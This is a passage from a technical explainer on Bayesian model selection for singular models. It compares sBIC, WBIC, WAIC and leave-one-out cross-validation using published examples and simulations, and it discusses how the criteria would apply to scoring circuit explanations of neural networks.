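4. The quadratic has $b_2 = 0.1 - 0.0201 = 0.0799$ and $c_2 = 0.6352 \times 0.1 = 0.0635$.
5. Its positive root is $L'_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-0.0799 + \sqrt{0.0064 + 0.2541}\right) = 0.2152$.
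6. With equal prior probabilities, the mixture's probability is $0.2152/(0.1 + 0.2152) = 0.68$.

BIC uses 0.0201 for the mixture, which gives $0.0201/(0.1 + 0.0201) = 0.17$. The two criteria therefore prefer different models on the same data.

As a check, the root should equal the weighted average it came from. With weights of 0.317 for one component and 0.683 for two, that average is $0.317 \times 0.6352 + 0.683 \times 0.0201 = 0.215$.

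About 94% of that average comes from the first term, which is calculated as if the second component didn't exist. The mixture scores well mainly because sBIC penalises its extra parameters only lightly if they are redundant. A probability of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence for a real second component. Even if the mixture fitted no better than the single curve, sBIC would give it a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.01 under BIC. The mixture becomes more probable than the single curve once it improves the log-likelihood by 1.8 nats under sBIC, or 4.6 under BIC.

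More data corrects this only slowly. If the truth is a single curve, the odds on the mixture under sBIC eventually shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, because the coefficients 3/4 and 1/2 differ by 1/4. Under BIC they shrink like $n^{-1}$. With the same gain of 3 nats at a million observations, sBIC still gives the mixture 0.31, while BIC gives it 0.00002. The exact marginal likelihood shrinks at the same slow rate as sBIC, so the slowness comes from the Bayesian comparison, not the approximation.

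### What the consistency theorem requires

Drton and Plummer proved that sBIC, like BIC, is consistent. The theorem covers a finite set of models that contains the truth. If two models in the set overlap, the overlap must also be in the set, which guarantees that there is a single smallest true model. There are three further assumptions:

- The best likelihoods of any two true models stay within a bounded ratio of each other.
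- The best likelihood of a false model falls exponentially behind that of a true one.
- For a given truth, a larger true model has a larger complexity penalty than a smaller one. And a given model's penalty is smaller when the truth lies in a smaller submodel.

In the proof, false models drop out of the average because their weights shrink exponentially with sample size. Among the true models, the smallest has the highest score and comes to dominate the average, so each larger model's penalty approaches the correct one for data from the smallest true model. Therefore, for almost every distribution in the smallest true model, the sBIC of any true model differs from its log marginal likelihood only by a bounded amount. BIC generally lacks this property in singular models.

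The first assumption can fail for Gaussian mixtures. If the means are unbounded, the log-likelihood gained from extra components can grow like $\log\log n$. Restricting the means to a bounded range avoids this.

Consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer sBIC. sBIC would remain consistent if the learning coefficients were replaced by any other numbers that satisfy the third assumption, and BIC is also consistent in many singular problems. Robert and Rousseau add that a penalty growing only like $\log\log n$ is sufficient for consistency. A stronger reason is that sBIC tracks the marginal likelihood, and Drton and Plummer tested this on two data sets that other statisticians had already analysed with full Bayesian methods.

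### Exchange rates

The first data set records the monthly exchange rates of six currencies against the British pound from 1975 to 1986, which gives 143 monthly changes. The question is how many common factors drive them. The R Project's *Factor Analysis*, a worked example for the sBIC software, reports a two-factor fit in which the franc, lira and mark depend mainly on one factor, the US and Canadian dollars depend mainly on the other, and the yen depends moderately on both.

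| Factors | Best log-likelihood | BIC | sBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −429.00 | −443.89 | −443.89 |
| 1 | −191.61 | −221.39 | −221.39 |
| 2 | −70.04 | −112.23 | −112.23 |
| 3 | −68.94 | −121.05 | −116.11 |

BIC and sBIC agree up to two factors because each added factor improves the fit so much that the smaller models get almost no weight in sBIC. A third factor improves the fit by only 1.1 nats. It increases the penalty by 9.9 nats (2 log 143) under BIC and by 5.0 nats under sBIC, which puts most of the weight on two factors being the true number.

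Lopes and West estimated the probabilities in 2004 by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that draws models and parameters in proportion to their posterior probability. Their estimate for the three-factor model was 12% under one prior and 2% under a slightly different one. sBIC gives 2.0%, and BIC gives 0.015%.

All four calculations choose two factors, so the data set tests only how strongly they favor that choice. BIC clearly favors it too strongly. The match between sBIC and the second prior is less impressive than it looks, because changing the prior alone moved the odds from about 7:1 to about 49:1. Drton and Plummer acknowledge that a comparison with two particular priors is subjective. They also drew ten smaller samples at each of four sizes, from 25 to 100 months. sBIC again followed the full Bayesian results much more closely than BIC did, but those runs used the prior that sBIC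 had already matched.

### Galaxies

The second data set contains the velocities of 82 galaxies in the direction of the constellation Corona Borealis. Clusters of similar velocities show how matter is arranged on large scales, and astronomers want to know how many clusters there are. Each component of the mixture has its own mean and variance.

Nobody had derived exact learning coefficients for this model, so Drton and Plummer used upper bounds. Suppose $M_i$ has $i$ components and the truth has $j$. The surplus components can have zero weight, which leaves their means and variances free and creates a flat region with $2(i-j)$ dimensions. Moving within that region doesn't change the distribution, so those dimensions shouldn't count:

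$$\lambda_{ij} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3i-1) - 2(i-j)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(i + 2j - 1)$$

A surplus component then adds 1/2 to the coefficient, or 2.2 nats at 82 observations. BIC adds 3/2, or 6.6 nats.

The bound above assumes a uniform prior on the mixture weights, which is the Dirichlet prior with $\phi = 1$. For general $\phi$, each surplus component adds $\phi/2$ to the bound, so $\phi = 3$ reproduces BIC. The table shows the scores from the R Project's *Gaussian Mixtures* as probabilities, with an added column for $\phi = 2$ calculated from the same log-likelihoods. The last column comes from Richardson and Green's full Bayesian analysis of 1997, with the probabilities rescaled to cover at most ten components.

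| Components | BIC | sBIC, $\phi = 2$ | sBIC, $\phi = 1$ | Full Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 17.6% | 12.4% | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 38.3% | 63.5% | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 16.0% | 46.3% | 20.9% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| 8–10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 23.2% |

With $\phi = 1$, sBIC and the full analysis both favour six components, while BIC favours three and gives six almost no probability. But sBIC still concentrates the probability much too heavily, putting 83% on five or six components where the full analysis puts 40%. The total variation distance from the full analysis is 0.43 for sBIC and 0.60 for BIC. Changing $\phi$ from 1 to 2 shifts the most probable number of components from six to five.

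The fitting is another source of error. In the R Project's run, the best log-likelihood falls from −185.84 with seven components to −186.78 with eight. The true maximum can't fall, because an eight-component mixture with one empty component equals a seven-component mixture. The software missed the best fit even after 100 random starts. Drton and Plummer used 5,000 starts for the published analysis, which also ranked six components first and five a close second.

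### The choice of prior

sBIC doesn't ask the analyst for a prior over parameters, but the coefficients depend on one. This matters most for mixtures whose components have many parameters. Take a survey with $r$ yes-or-no questions and respondents who fall into hidden classes, each with its own $r$ answer probabilities. An empty class leaves all $r$ probabilities free, so under a uniform prior on the class sizes a surplus class costs only 1/2, however many questions there are. BIC charges $(r+1)/2$.

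In Drton and Plummer's simulations, penalties that light led to too many classes. They advise against the uniform prior as a default for such mixtures and suggest $\phi = (r+1)/2$ or $\phi = r/2 + 1$. For the galaxy data, where $r = 2$, these are 1.5 and 2, and either value would have given a heavier penalty than the one they used.

With the suggested values, sBIC may select the number of classes better, but it no longer approximates the marginal likelihood under a smooth prior that is positive for every value of the component parameters. Such a prior can't produce coefficients as large as those for $\phi > r/2$, because two components can also become redundant by merging.

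The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published Drton and Plummer's paper in 2017 with comments from other statisticians, several of which concern the prior. Robert and Rousseau ask why anyone should average approximations in a Bayesian way when they could compute the marginal likelihood itself. They don't think avoiding a prior is a good reason, because the formula is justified only for samples so large that the prior no longer matters. They also note that sBIC needs a bounded parameter space. Drton and Plummer suggest replacing the best fit with a posterior mean or mode when the space is unbounded, but Robert and Rousseau object that these also depend on the prior.

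Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in their comment on the paper, contrast sBIC with WBIC, which requires an explicit prior. They cite earlier work by Cameron and Pettitt showing that the galaxies probabilities are sensitive to the prior. They also found that WBIC tends to overestimate the marginal likelihood of Gaussian mixtures, and they ask whether sBIC does too. The galaxies table can't show whether it does, because an overestimate shared by all the models cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities.

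The exchange-rate results support Robert and Rousseau's objection. The odds under the two priors differed by a factor of about seven, and a single sBIC score can't show that kind of difference. When a full calculation is feasible, it is better to run it under several priors, which is how Robert and Rousseau recommend examining posteriors. sBIC is still useful as a quick first estimate that needs no sampling.

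### The choice of models

The sBIC of a model also depends on which smaller models the analyst includes. If the single bell curve were left out of the earlier example, the mixture would be the smallest candidate and its score would equal its BIC. The score would fall from −1.54 to −3.91 with the same data. For the galaxies, removing the one- and two-component models lowers the three-component score by only 0.002 nats, because those models fit so badly that they had almost no weight. Omitting a submodel matters when it fits nearly as well as the larger model.

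Drton and Plummer would prefer a score that doesn't refer to other models. That would require an expansion of the marginal likelihood that holds uniformly as the truth approaches a smaller model, and they know of no such result for any statistical example. Robert and Rousseau find the dependence on other models strange but not crucial, since a marginal likelihood means little except in comparison with others. They think the dependence is a much bigger problem when there are many models.

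sBIC is hard to apply to circuits because it requires fitting every submodel, and an explanation with 20 optional components has 2²⁰ submodels, about a million. Drton and Plummer say it is not clear how to combine sBIC with a greedy search, which would add or remove one component at a time. Averaging only over neighbouring submodels might work, but they had not explored it. An analyst comparing circuits would probably have to choose a short sequence of nested explanations in advance and justify leaving out the rest.

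### When only bounds are available

The remaining requirement is the table of learning coefficients. Software by Weihs (2016) provides coefficients or bounds for six model families: reduced-rank regression, factor analysis, binomial mixtures, Gaussian mixtures, latent class models (the survey example) and latent forests, which link observed variables through a branching network of hidden ones. Reduced-rank regression is the most similar of these to an attention head.

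For a new model, subtracting the flat dimensions is often only a little harder than counting parameters. In the example with two bell curves, the flat region has one dimension when the truth is a single curve, so the bound on the learning coefficient is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Using 1 instead of the exact 3/4 changes $L'_{21}$ to 0.2009 and the mixture's probability to 0.52. BIC gives a probability of 0.17 and the exact coefficients give 0.68, so the bound recovers about two-thirds of the difference.

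## Scoring models by sampling or by predictive accuracy

WBIC scores a model without a table of learning coefficients. The analyst draws many parameter settings and averages their losses.

### One temperature in place of many

Write $nL_n(\theta)$ for the total loss at a setting $\theta$, meaning minus the log-likelihood of all $n$ observations. Sampling uses a tempered posterior, which weights each setting by its prior times its likelihood raised to a power $\beta$:

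$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto \varphi(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)^{\beta}$$

The power $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the data have no influence and the tempered posterior is just the prior. At $\beta = 1$ it is the ordinary posterior. If $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ stands for an average over this distribution, the free energy is the area under the average loss between those two temperatures:

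$$F_n = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[nL_n(\theta)\right]d\beta$$

This holds because $-\log\int p(D \mid \theta)^\beta\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$ is zero at $\beta = 0$ and equals the free energy at $\beta = 1$, and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is the average loss. For the flexible coin model and six heads in ten tosses, the average loss falls from 10 nats at $\beta = 0$ to 7.17 at $\beta = 1$. The area under the curve is 7.75, the free energy calculated earlier.

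Tracing the whole curve takes a sampling run at each of many temperatures, which Watanabe (2012) says in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* requires a huge amount of computation. But the average loss falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, so at exactly one temperature it equals the area under the curve. For the coin, this happens at $\beta = 0.34$.

That temperature depends on the data, the model and the prior, so the analyst doesn't know it in advance. In large samples, though, the average loss at $\beta$ is about $nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda/\beta$, while the free energy is about $nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda\log n$. The two agree when $\beta = 1/\log n$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This gives

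$$\mathrm{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_{1/\log n}\left[nL_n(\theta)\right]$$

A lower WBIC is better. For the ten tosses, $1/\log 10$ is 0.43 and WBIC is 7.59 nats. The exact value is 7.75 nats, and BIC with its sign reversed is 7.88.

Watanabe proved that WBIC has the same two leading terms as the free energy, even in singular models. In some singular models, a random error remains that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. If the model contains the true distribution, the error's standard deviation is below $\sqrt{\lambda\log n/2}$, which is 4.2 nats for $\lambda = 5$ and $n = 1000$. This error vanishes in regular models and in reduced-rank regression. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015) found in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* that WBIC can also overestimate the marginal likelihood in small samples.

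### The procedure

1. Choose a prior for every free parameter. It has to be a proper distribution that sums to one.
2. Draw parameter settings from the tempered posterior at $\beta = 1/\log n$, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo.
3. Compute the total loss on all $n$ observations at each sampled setting, and average.
4. Check the sampler by repeating the run from different starting points. The averages should agree to well within the difference between the rivals.

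Tempering makes the second step easier because it flattens the distribution, so that 10,000 observations count as about 1,086. The fourth step still matters because the near-optimal settings of a singular model can form several intersecting valleys, and a sampler may stay in one of them.

Variational inference, a faster method that replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, is not a safe substitute for sampling. According to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, the free energy it gives for a singular model has a different coefficient of $\log n$ than the true free energy.

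### Watanabe's demonstration

Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. He generated 100 data sets of 500 observations and compared models of rank 1 to 6. For each model, he discarded the sampler's first 50,000 steps, then kept every hundredth parameter setting until he had 2,000. WBIC was lowest for rank 3 in all 100 data sets.

The same samples also give an estimate of the learning coefficient. Since the average loss at $\beta$ is about $nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda/\beta$, subtracting the averages at two temperatures removes the misfit:

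$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta_1}[nL_n(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\beta_2}[nL_n(\theta)]}{1/\beta_1 - 1/\beta_2}$$

Watanabe used $\beta_1 = 1/\log n$ and $\beta_2 = 1.5/\log n$. For the second temperature, he reweighted the settings he already had instead of running the sampler again. The table gives averages over the 100 data sets and, for comparison, half the effective dimension, the value BIC would use.

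| Rank | WBIC above rank 3 (nats) | Exact $\lambda$ | Estimated $\lambda$ | Half the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,828.7 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3,017.9 | 10 | 9.93 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 15 | 14.69 | 16 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 16 | 15.74 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 17 | 16.53 | 18 |

The estimates come close to the exact values without any information about the true rank. They are sensitive to sampling error, however. With 500 observations the denominator is only 2.07, so an error of one nat in the difference shifts the estimate by about 0.5. (The LLC estimator applies a similar idea near one trained setting of a network's weights.)

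The experiment was an easy test of model selection. The noise was so small that ranks 1 and 2 lost by thousands of nats, and BIC, which penalizes surplus ranks more heavily, would almost certainly have chosen rank 3 as well. The advantage of WBIC is a more accurate estimate of the free energy. In a later experiment, reported in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe (2022) fitted a rank-6 model to 200 noisy 8×8 matrices whose true mean had rank 2. Relative to the loss of the true distribution, the formula with the correct coefficient gave a free energy of about 96 nats, compared with 98 for WBIC and 128 for BIC.

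### WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

WAIC also needs a sample of parameter settings, but from the ordinary posterior. In total nats, with lower again better, it is

$$\mathrm{WAIC} = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid D) + \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[\log p(x_i \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $p(x_i \mid D)$ is the probability of observation $x_i$ averaged over the posterior. The first sum is the loss on the data already seen, which is too optimistic because the model has learned from those data. The second corrects for this. It measures how much the posterior settings disagree about each observation, and it plays the part that the parameter count plays in AIC. (Some authors divide the whole expression by $n$, and others double it.)

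For six heads in ten tosses, the flexible model's first sum is 6.74 and its correction is 0.94, close to its parameter count of 1. Its WAIC is 7.67. The fair-coin model has no free parameters, so its correction is zero and its WAIC is 6.93.

Leave-one-out cross-validation measures prediction more directly. The analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the loss on the removed observation, and repeats this for all $n$ observations. For the coin, the losses total 7.68, almost the same as WAIC. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) proves that the two agree closely in large samples, including for singular models, provided the observations are independent.

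In the same paper, Watanabe fitted a neural network with three hidden units to data from a network with one, using 100 data sets of 200 observations each. WAIC and cross-validation had a correlation of 0.996, and both were about right on average. But WAIC had a correlation of −0.87 with the fitted network's real error on new data. Watanabe proved that a model's excess loss on new data and its excess cross-validation loss add up to about $2\lambda/n$, so when one is unusually low, the other is unusually high. WAIC therefore estimates how well a model predicts on average over data sets of this kind, but is a poor guide to whether a particular fit predicts unusually well.

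WAIC and cross-validation estimate the excess loss of an over-large singular model much more accurately than AIC does. In the experiment with 8×8 matrices, the rank-6 model's actual excess loss averaged 0.117 nats per observation. WAIC and cross-validation both estimated 0.118, while AIC estimated 0.150.

### When single observations dominate

Fitting the model $n$ times is slow, but a single set of posterior samples is enough to estimate all $n$ leave-one-out predictions. Weighting each sampled parameter setting $\theta$ by $1/p(x_i \mid \theta)$ removes the influence of observation $i$. If a few settings give $x_i a tiny probability, their weights become very large and can dominate the estimate. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (2022) notes that the estimate can even have infinite variance.

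In *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) stabilize the estimate by fitting a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights and replacing them with smoother values. The fitted shape parameter $k$ also indicates whether the estimate is reliable. The weights have finite variance when $k$ is below 0.5, and the estimate is still usable up to about 0.7. Above that, they advise refitting the model without the affected observation. If $k$ is above 0.7 for many observations, they recommend K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into perhaps ten parts and refits the model once for each.

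For WAIC they suggest a rougher check, based on simulations: distrust the result if the variance term of any single observation exceeds 0.4.

A good circuit explanation can trigger this warning. Suppose an explanation has an unknown error rate with a uniform prior, and mispredicts one of 1,000 interventions. The log probability of that miss varies widely across the posterior, giving it a variance term of 0.64. WAIC is still close to exact cross-validation here, since the miss adds 6.86 nats to the WAIC loss and 6.91 to the cross-validation loss. With two misses, each has a variance term of 0.39 and the warning disappears.

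Neither check detects problems caused by dependent observations. WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation both need a likelihood that splits into one factor per observation, as *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (2026) points out. If interventions on the same prompt are counted as separate observations, the ones left in may reveal the result of the one left out.

Differences between scores also need a standard error, which *Efficient Bayesian inference for non-linear association structures in joint models* (2026) computes from the differences on individual observations. If one explanation beats another by an average of 0.01 nats per test over 1,000 tests, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the total advantage is 10 nats with a standard error of 9.5, which is too uncertain to choose between the two explanations.

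### Evidence or prediction

Over $n$ observations, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\log n$ to the free energy but only about $\lambda$ to the expected total loss on $n$ new observations. Watanabe concludes that one cannot optimize both scores at once.

When two regular models differ only by one useless parameter, WAIC behaves like AIC in large samples and selects the larger model about 16% of the time, however much data there is. BIC and WBIC select it about 0.9% of the time with a thousand observations and 0.02% of the time with a million. This hardly matters for prediction, because with a thousand observations the useless parameter adds only about 0.0005 nats to the loss on each new observation.

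Gelman and colleagues value predictive scores because models with entirely different parameters can predict the same measurements, so the scores put even wrong models on a common scale. Rather than choose between two non-nested models, they prefer to build a larger one that contains both and use predictive scores to see what each contributes. In the group-multiplication dispute, Wu and colleagues similarly arrived at an explanation with parts of both rivals.

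They also do not always choose the model with the best score. For a coaching programme in eight schools, the model with the same effect in every school had the best predictive score, but they preferred one in which the effect varies because they did not believe the variation was exactly zero. They warn that the score of the best model chosen from many will be too optimistic.

The first argument for using the marginal likelihood, or evidence, is that it helps judge which explanation is true. The ratio of two explanations' marginal likelihoods converts the odds someone gave them beforehand into the odds they should give them now, and no predictive score does this. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) discusses a formula for converting AIC differences into such odds, but calls it quite rough and advises anyone who wants the ratio of marginal likelihoods to compute it.

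Evidence also measures prediction, but more strictly than WAIC. The probability of a data set is the probability of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The free energy, which is the negative log of the evidence, is therefore the total log loss of a model that starts from its prior and predicts each observation from the ones before it. WAIC measures only how well the model predicts new data after learning from the full data set.

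Those early predictions make the free energy sensitive to the prior. Widening one parameter's prior tenfold adds about 2.3 nats, however much data there is. In a regular model, the prior's effect on expected predictive loss shrinks like $1/n^2$. An advocate of evidence can defend the free energy's sensitivity convincingly only when there are real grounds for the prior. The defence is that the prior is part of the hypothesis, and that an explanation compatible with almost any connection strength deserves less credit for fitting the one observed.

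When no finite model is exactly right, Watanabe considers a small learning coefficient an advantage, because it lets the analyst use a large model with little loss of predictive accuracy. But a small coefficient also makes the true model harder to identify when there is one. To identify it, Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at the singular parameter settings and raises the coefficient to at least half the parameter count.

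### Which aim suits which question

Free energy is the better criterion when the goal is to identify the mechanism. An explanation that includes an attention head with no role in the behaviour makes a false claim about the network, but it predicts almost as well as one that leaves the head out, so a predictive score barely penalises it. Using free energy for this purpose, like using BIC, assumes that one of the candidates could be right, or at least that the analyst has decided how much misfit to accept.

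Cross-validation is the natural choice for predicting what the network will do on new inputs. An engineer who wants to know how often a model will fail next month loses little if the explanation includes an attention head that has no effect.

WAIC is less suitable for that second purpose, because it can measure how well a model predicts new outputs at inputs already in the data. In the eight-schools study, Gelman and colleagues could compute WAIC for a model with a separate effect for each school. They could not cross-validate the model, because under it, data from seven schools provide no information about the eighth. Similarly, a lookup table of a network's outputs cannot predict the output for an input it doesn't contain, and only a test that leaves out whole inputs will reveal this. Even that test estimates accuracy on new inputs only if they resemble the old ones.

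| Criterion | Requirements | Computing cost per model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | Best fit, parameter count, regular model | One fit | Free energy |
| sBIC | Best fits of the model and its submodels, learning coefficients or bounds | One fit, plus one for each submodel | Free energy |
| WBIC | Proper prior, sampler at $\beta = 1/\log n$ | One sampling run | Free energy |
| AIC | Best fit, parameter count, regular model | One fit | Loss on new data |
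| WAIC | Prior, sampler at $\beta = 1$, independent observations | One sampling run | Loss on new data, often at the same inputs |
| Leave-one-out with smoothed weights | As for WAIC | One sampling run, plus refits for flagged observations | Loss on new data at new inputs |
| K-fold cross-validation | Prior, sampler, independent groups of observations | $K$ sampling runs, often ten | Loss on new data at new inputs |

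## How often the criteria choose wrongly in limited samples

BIC and sBIC are both consistent under suitable conditions, so with enough data both select the smallest true model. Statisticians measure how often they fail to select it with 50 or 300 observations by generating data from a known model, running each criterion and counting the errors. BIC usually errs by choosing too small a model, while sBIC can choose one that is too small or too large.

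### Finding the rank of a matrix

Drton and Plummer simulated reduced-rank regression with 15 predictors, 10 responses and a true rank of 5. They fixed the coefficient matrix's nonzero singular values at 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and drew its singular vectors at random in each of 200 runs per sample size. With 300 observations, BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in virtually every run, while sBIC chose rank 5 in the vast majority. With 1,000 observations, BIC wrongly chose rank 4 in two runs and sBIC wrongly chose rank 6 in two.

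With 300 observations, BIC usually rejects the fifth rank because the added penalty exceeds the gain in fit. Leaving out the weakest direction worsens the fit by 0.4²/2, or 0.08 nats per observation, which comes to 24 nats. Fitting that direction also captures some noise, which adds roughly 9 nats to the gain, but BIC's penalty for the fifth rank is 8 log 300, or 45.6 nats. If the true rank were 4, a fifth rank would add only 3 to the learning coefficient, so sBIC accepts it once the gain exceeds about 18 nats. With 1,000 observations, the gain is about 89 nats and BIC's penalty is 55, so both criteria accept the fifth rank.

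sBIC's lighter penalty gives it a smaller margin against noise. With 1,000 observations, a useless sixth direction typically improves the fit by about 11 nats by chance. sBIC accepts the direction if the improvement is at least about 18 nats, which occasionally happens by chance alone.

WBIC's choices varied more than those of the other two criteria. Drton and Plummer used the default priors from Watanabe's published code, which give every matrix entry a standard deviation of 10, and they expect priors suited to the problem to improve the results. In their comment on the paper, Friel and colleagues suggest that WBIC's tendency to overestimate the marginal likelihood may also explain the variation.

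Drton and Plummer also simulated counts from a mixture of four binomial distributions. Again, sBIC needed less data than BIC to identify the true number of components. Nobody had derived all the exact learning coefficients for this model, so they used two sets of upper bounds instead. sBIC outperformed BIC with either set and did best with the tighter one.

### Counting classes in survey data

Drton and Plummer report their most detailed error rates for latent class models of surveys with yes-or-no questions. They drew 100 samples for each design and sample size, and used each criterion to select a number of classes from one to six. For sBIC, they tried many values of $\phi$, the parameter of the prior on class sizes. The table shows how many of the 100 samples led to the right number of classes; $r$ is the number of questions.

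| Design | Respondents | BIC | sBIC, $\phi=(r+1)/2$ | sBIC, $\phi=r/2$ | sBIC, $\phi=r/2-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions, 4 equal classes | 50 | 3 | 79 | 85 | 61 |
| | 100 | 53 | 100 | 96 | 62 |
| | 200 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 78 |
| 8 questions, 4 unequal classes | 200 | 4 | 47 | 53 | 59 |
| | 500 | 47 | 97 | 98 | 82 |
| 10 questions, 4 unequal classes | 200 | 15 | 83 | 84 | 67 |
| 15 questions, 3 equal classes | 50 | 100 | 88 | 82 | 51 |
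| | 200 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 68 |
| | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 50 respondents in four equal classes, BIC chose one class in 32 samples, two in 39 and three in 26. Unequal classes are harder for every criterion. When the largest class held 15/21 of the population and the smallest 1/21, a sample of 100 contained about five people from the smallest class. At that sample size, with eight questions, BIC never chose four classes, while sBIC with $\phi=4$ chose four in 32 samples.

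BIC did best in the design with 15 questions. Models with one or two classes fit those data so badly that no criterion ever chose them, so BIC's heavy penalty did not make it choose too few classes. Lighter penalties led to choosing too many. With 50 respondents and $\phi=7.5$, sBIC chose four classes instead of the true three in 18 of the 100 samples.

A uniform prior on class sizes ($\phi=1$) did far worse. With this prior, in the designs with four classes, sBIC chose six classes, the most allowed, in all but a handful of samples. With 15 questions, sBIC chose six classes in every sample for every $\phi$ up to 3. With eight questions, four equal classes and 500 respondents, it was right in only 1% of samples for $\phi=1.5$, 18% for $\phi=2$ and 57% for $\phi=2.5$.

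sBIC can choose too many classes because it starts from the best fit, which improves by chance whenever a model gains parameters. A surplus class in the eight-question survey has nine parameters. In a regular model, nine useless parameters improve the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats on average. With 500 respondents, sBIC under the uniform prior penalizes the surplus class by only 3.1 nats, while BIC penalizes it by 28.0.

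In a circuit explanation, a surplus variable with separate priors on its gain and its 768-dimensional direction adds only 4.6 nats to sBIC's penalty at 10,000 observations. But if the outputs respond to all 768 components of the direction, fitting them to noise improves the best log-likelihood by about 384 nats, so sBIC would accept almost any extra variable. The exact marginal likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it averages over directions instead of using the best one.

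Drton and Plummer's advice to set $\phi$ to $r/2$ or slightly more has a theoretical basis, but they also evaluated it on these four designs, so it may work less well on others.

### How far WBIC misses the free energy

Friel and colleagues checked WBIC against more accurate calculations. In one example, two non-nested models with the same number of parameters predict the strength of 42 pine specimens, one from density and the other from density adjusted for resin content. In another, two models predict diabetes in 532 women, one with age as a predictor and one without. The researchers ran each comparison twice, the second time with a unit-information prior, which carries about as much information as one observation.

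The table gives WBIC's error for each model. A negative error means WBIC was below the free energy. The last two columns give the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods.

| Data | Prior | WBIC error, two models (nats) | Reference Bayes factor | Bayes factor from WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine | informative | −1.8, −1.9 | 4,554 | 4,469 |
| Pine | unit-information | +3.8, +4.6 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
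| Diabetes | vague | −5.8, −6.4 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Diabetes | unit-information | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

WBIC usually underestimated the free energy, and so overestimated the marginal likelihood. The exception was the pine data with the unit-information prior. Much of the error cancels when two models have similar parameters and priors, so the Bayes factors are more accurate than the individual estimates. For example, the estimates for the diabetes models under the vague prior were each off by about 6 nats, but the Bayes factor was off by a factor of only 1.5.

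The errors need not cancel when one model has more parameters than the other, because WBIC barely depends on the width of the prior. Friel and colleagues show this with a normal distribution whose mean is unknown, where WBIC and the free energy both have exact formulas. With 50 observations, WBIC is about 1.2 nats below the free energy when the prior variance is 10, 2.3 when it is 100 and 3.5 when it is 1,000. A wider prior raises the free energy, but at WBIC's temperature the data already outweigh the prior, so WBIC hardly changes. If every parameter has a wide prior, each extra parameter makes WBIC underestimate the free energy more.

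For one of the pine models, WBIC used an inverse temperature of 0.27, whereas about 0.19 would have given the exact answer. Friel and colleagues proved that at the ideal temperature, the tempered posterior is equally far in KL divergence from the prior and the ordinary posterior, but nobody can yet use this result to find that temperature in practice. On the diabetes data, WBIC took about a tenth of the time needed to trace the whole temperature curve.

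### Imai's correction

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified a term that makes WBIC too optimistic. Written as a free energy, the average value of WBIC is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WBIC}] = \mathbb{E}[nL_n(\theta_0)] + \lambda\log n - \nu + o(1)$$

where $o(1)$ stands for terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The quantity $\nu$, called the singular fluctuation, is always positive. To estimate it, Imai takes the variance of each observation's log-likelihood across the sampled parameter settings, adds up these variances, and multiplies the sum by half the inverse temperature. This needs no new sampling, and the sum has the same form as the correction term in WAIC. Adding the estimate back to WBIC removes the bias relative to the first two terms of the free energy.

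In tests, the correction brought every estimate closer to the free energy:

| Model | WBIC error (nats) | Error after correction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pine, density | −2.04 | −0.03 |
| Pine, adjusted density | −2.38 | −0.87 |
| Two bell curves fitted to data from one, $n=50$ | −0.96 | −0.42 |
| Two bell curves fitted to data from one, $n=200$ | −1.03 | −0.44 |

But the correction made the comparison between the two pine models less accurate. The exact difference in free energy is 8.42 nats in favour of the adjusted density. WBIC gives 8.77 and the corrected version gives 9.27, so the error grew from 0.34 nats to 0.84. Someone choosing between rivals needs an accurate difference, and this example shows that reducing the bias of each score doesn't guarantee one.

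The correction also can't fix the problem with wide priors. In the bell-curve example, $\nu$ is about 1/2 whatever the prior variance, while the bias ranges from 1.2 to 3.5 nats. With a prior variance of 1, WBIC is only about 0.2 nats too low, so adding 1/2 would overshoot. The free energy also has bounded terms that depend on the prior. Imai's formula omits these terms, which Imai describes as hard to identify.

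### Computing the penalty by simulation

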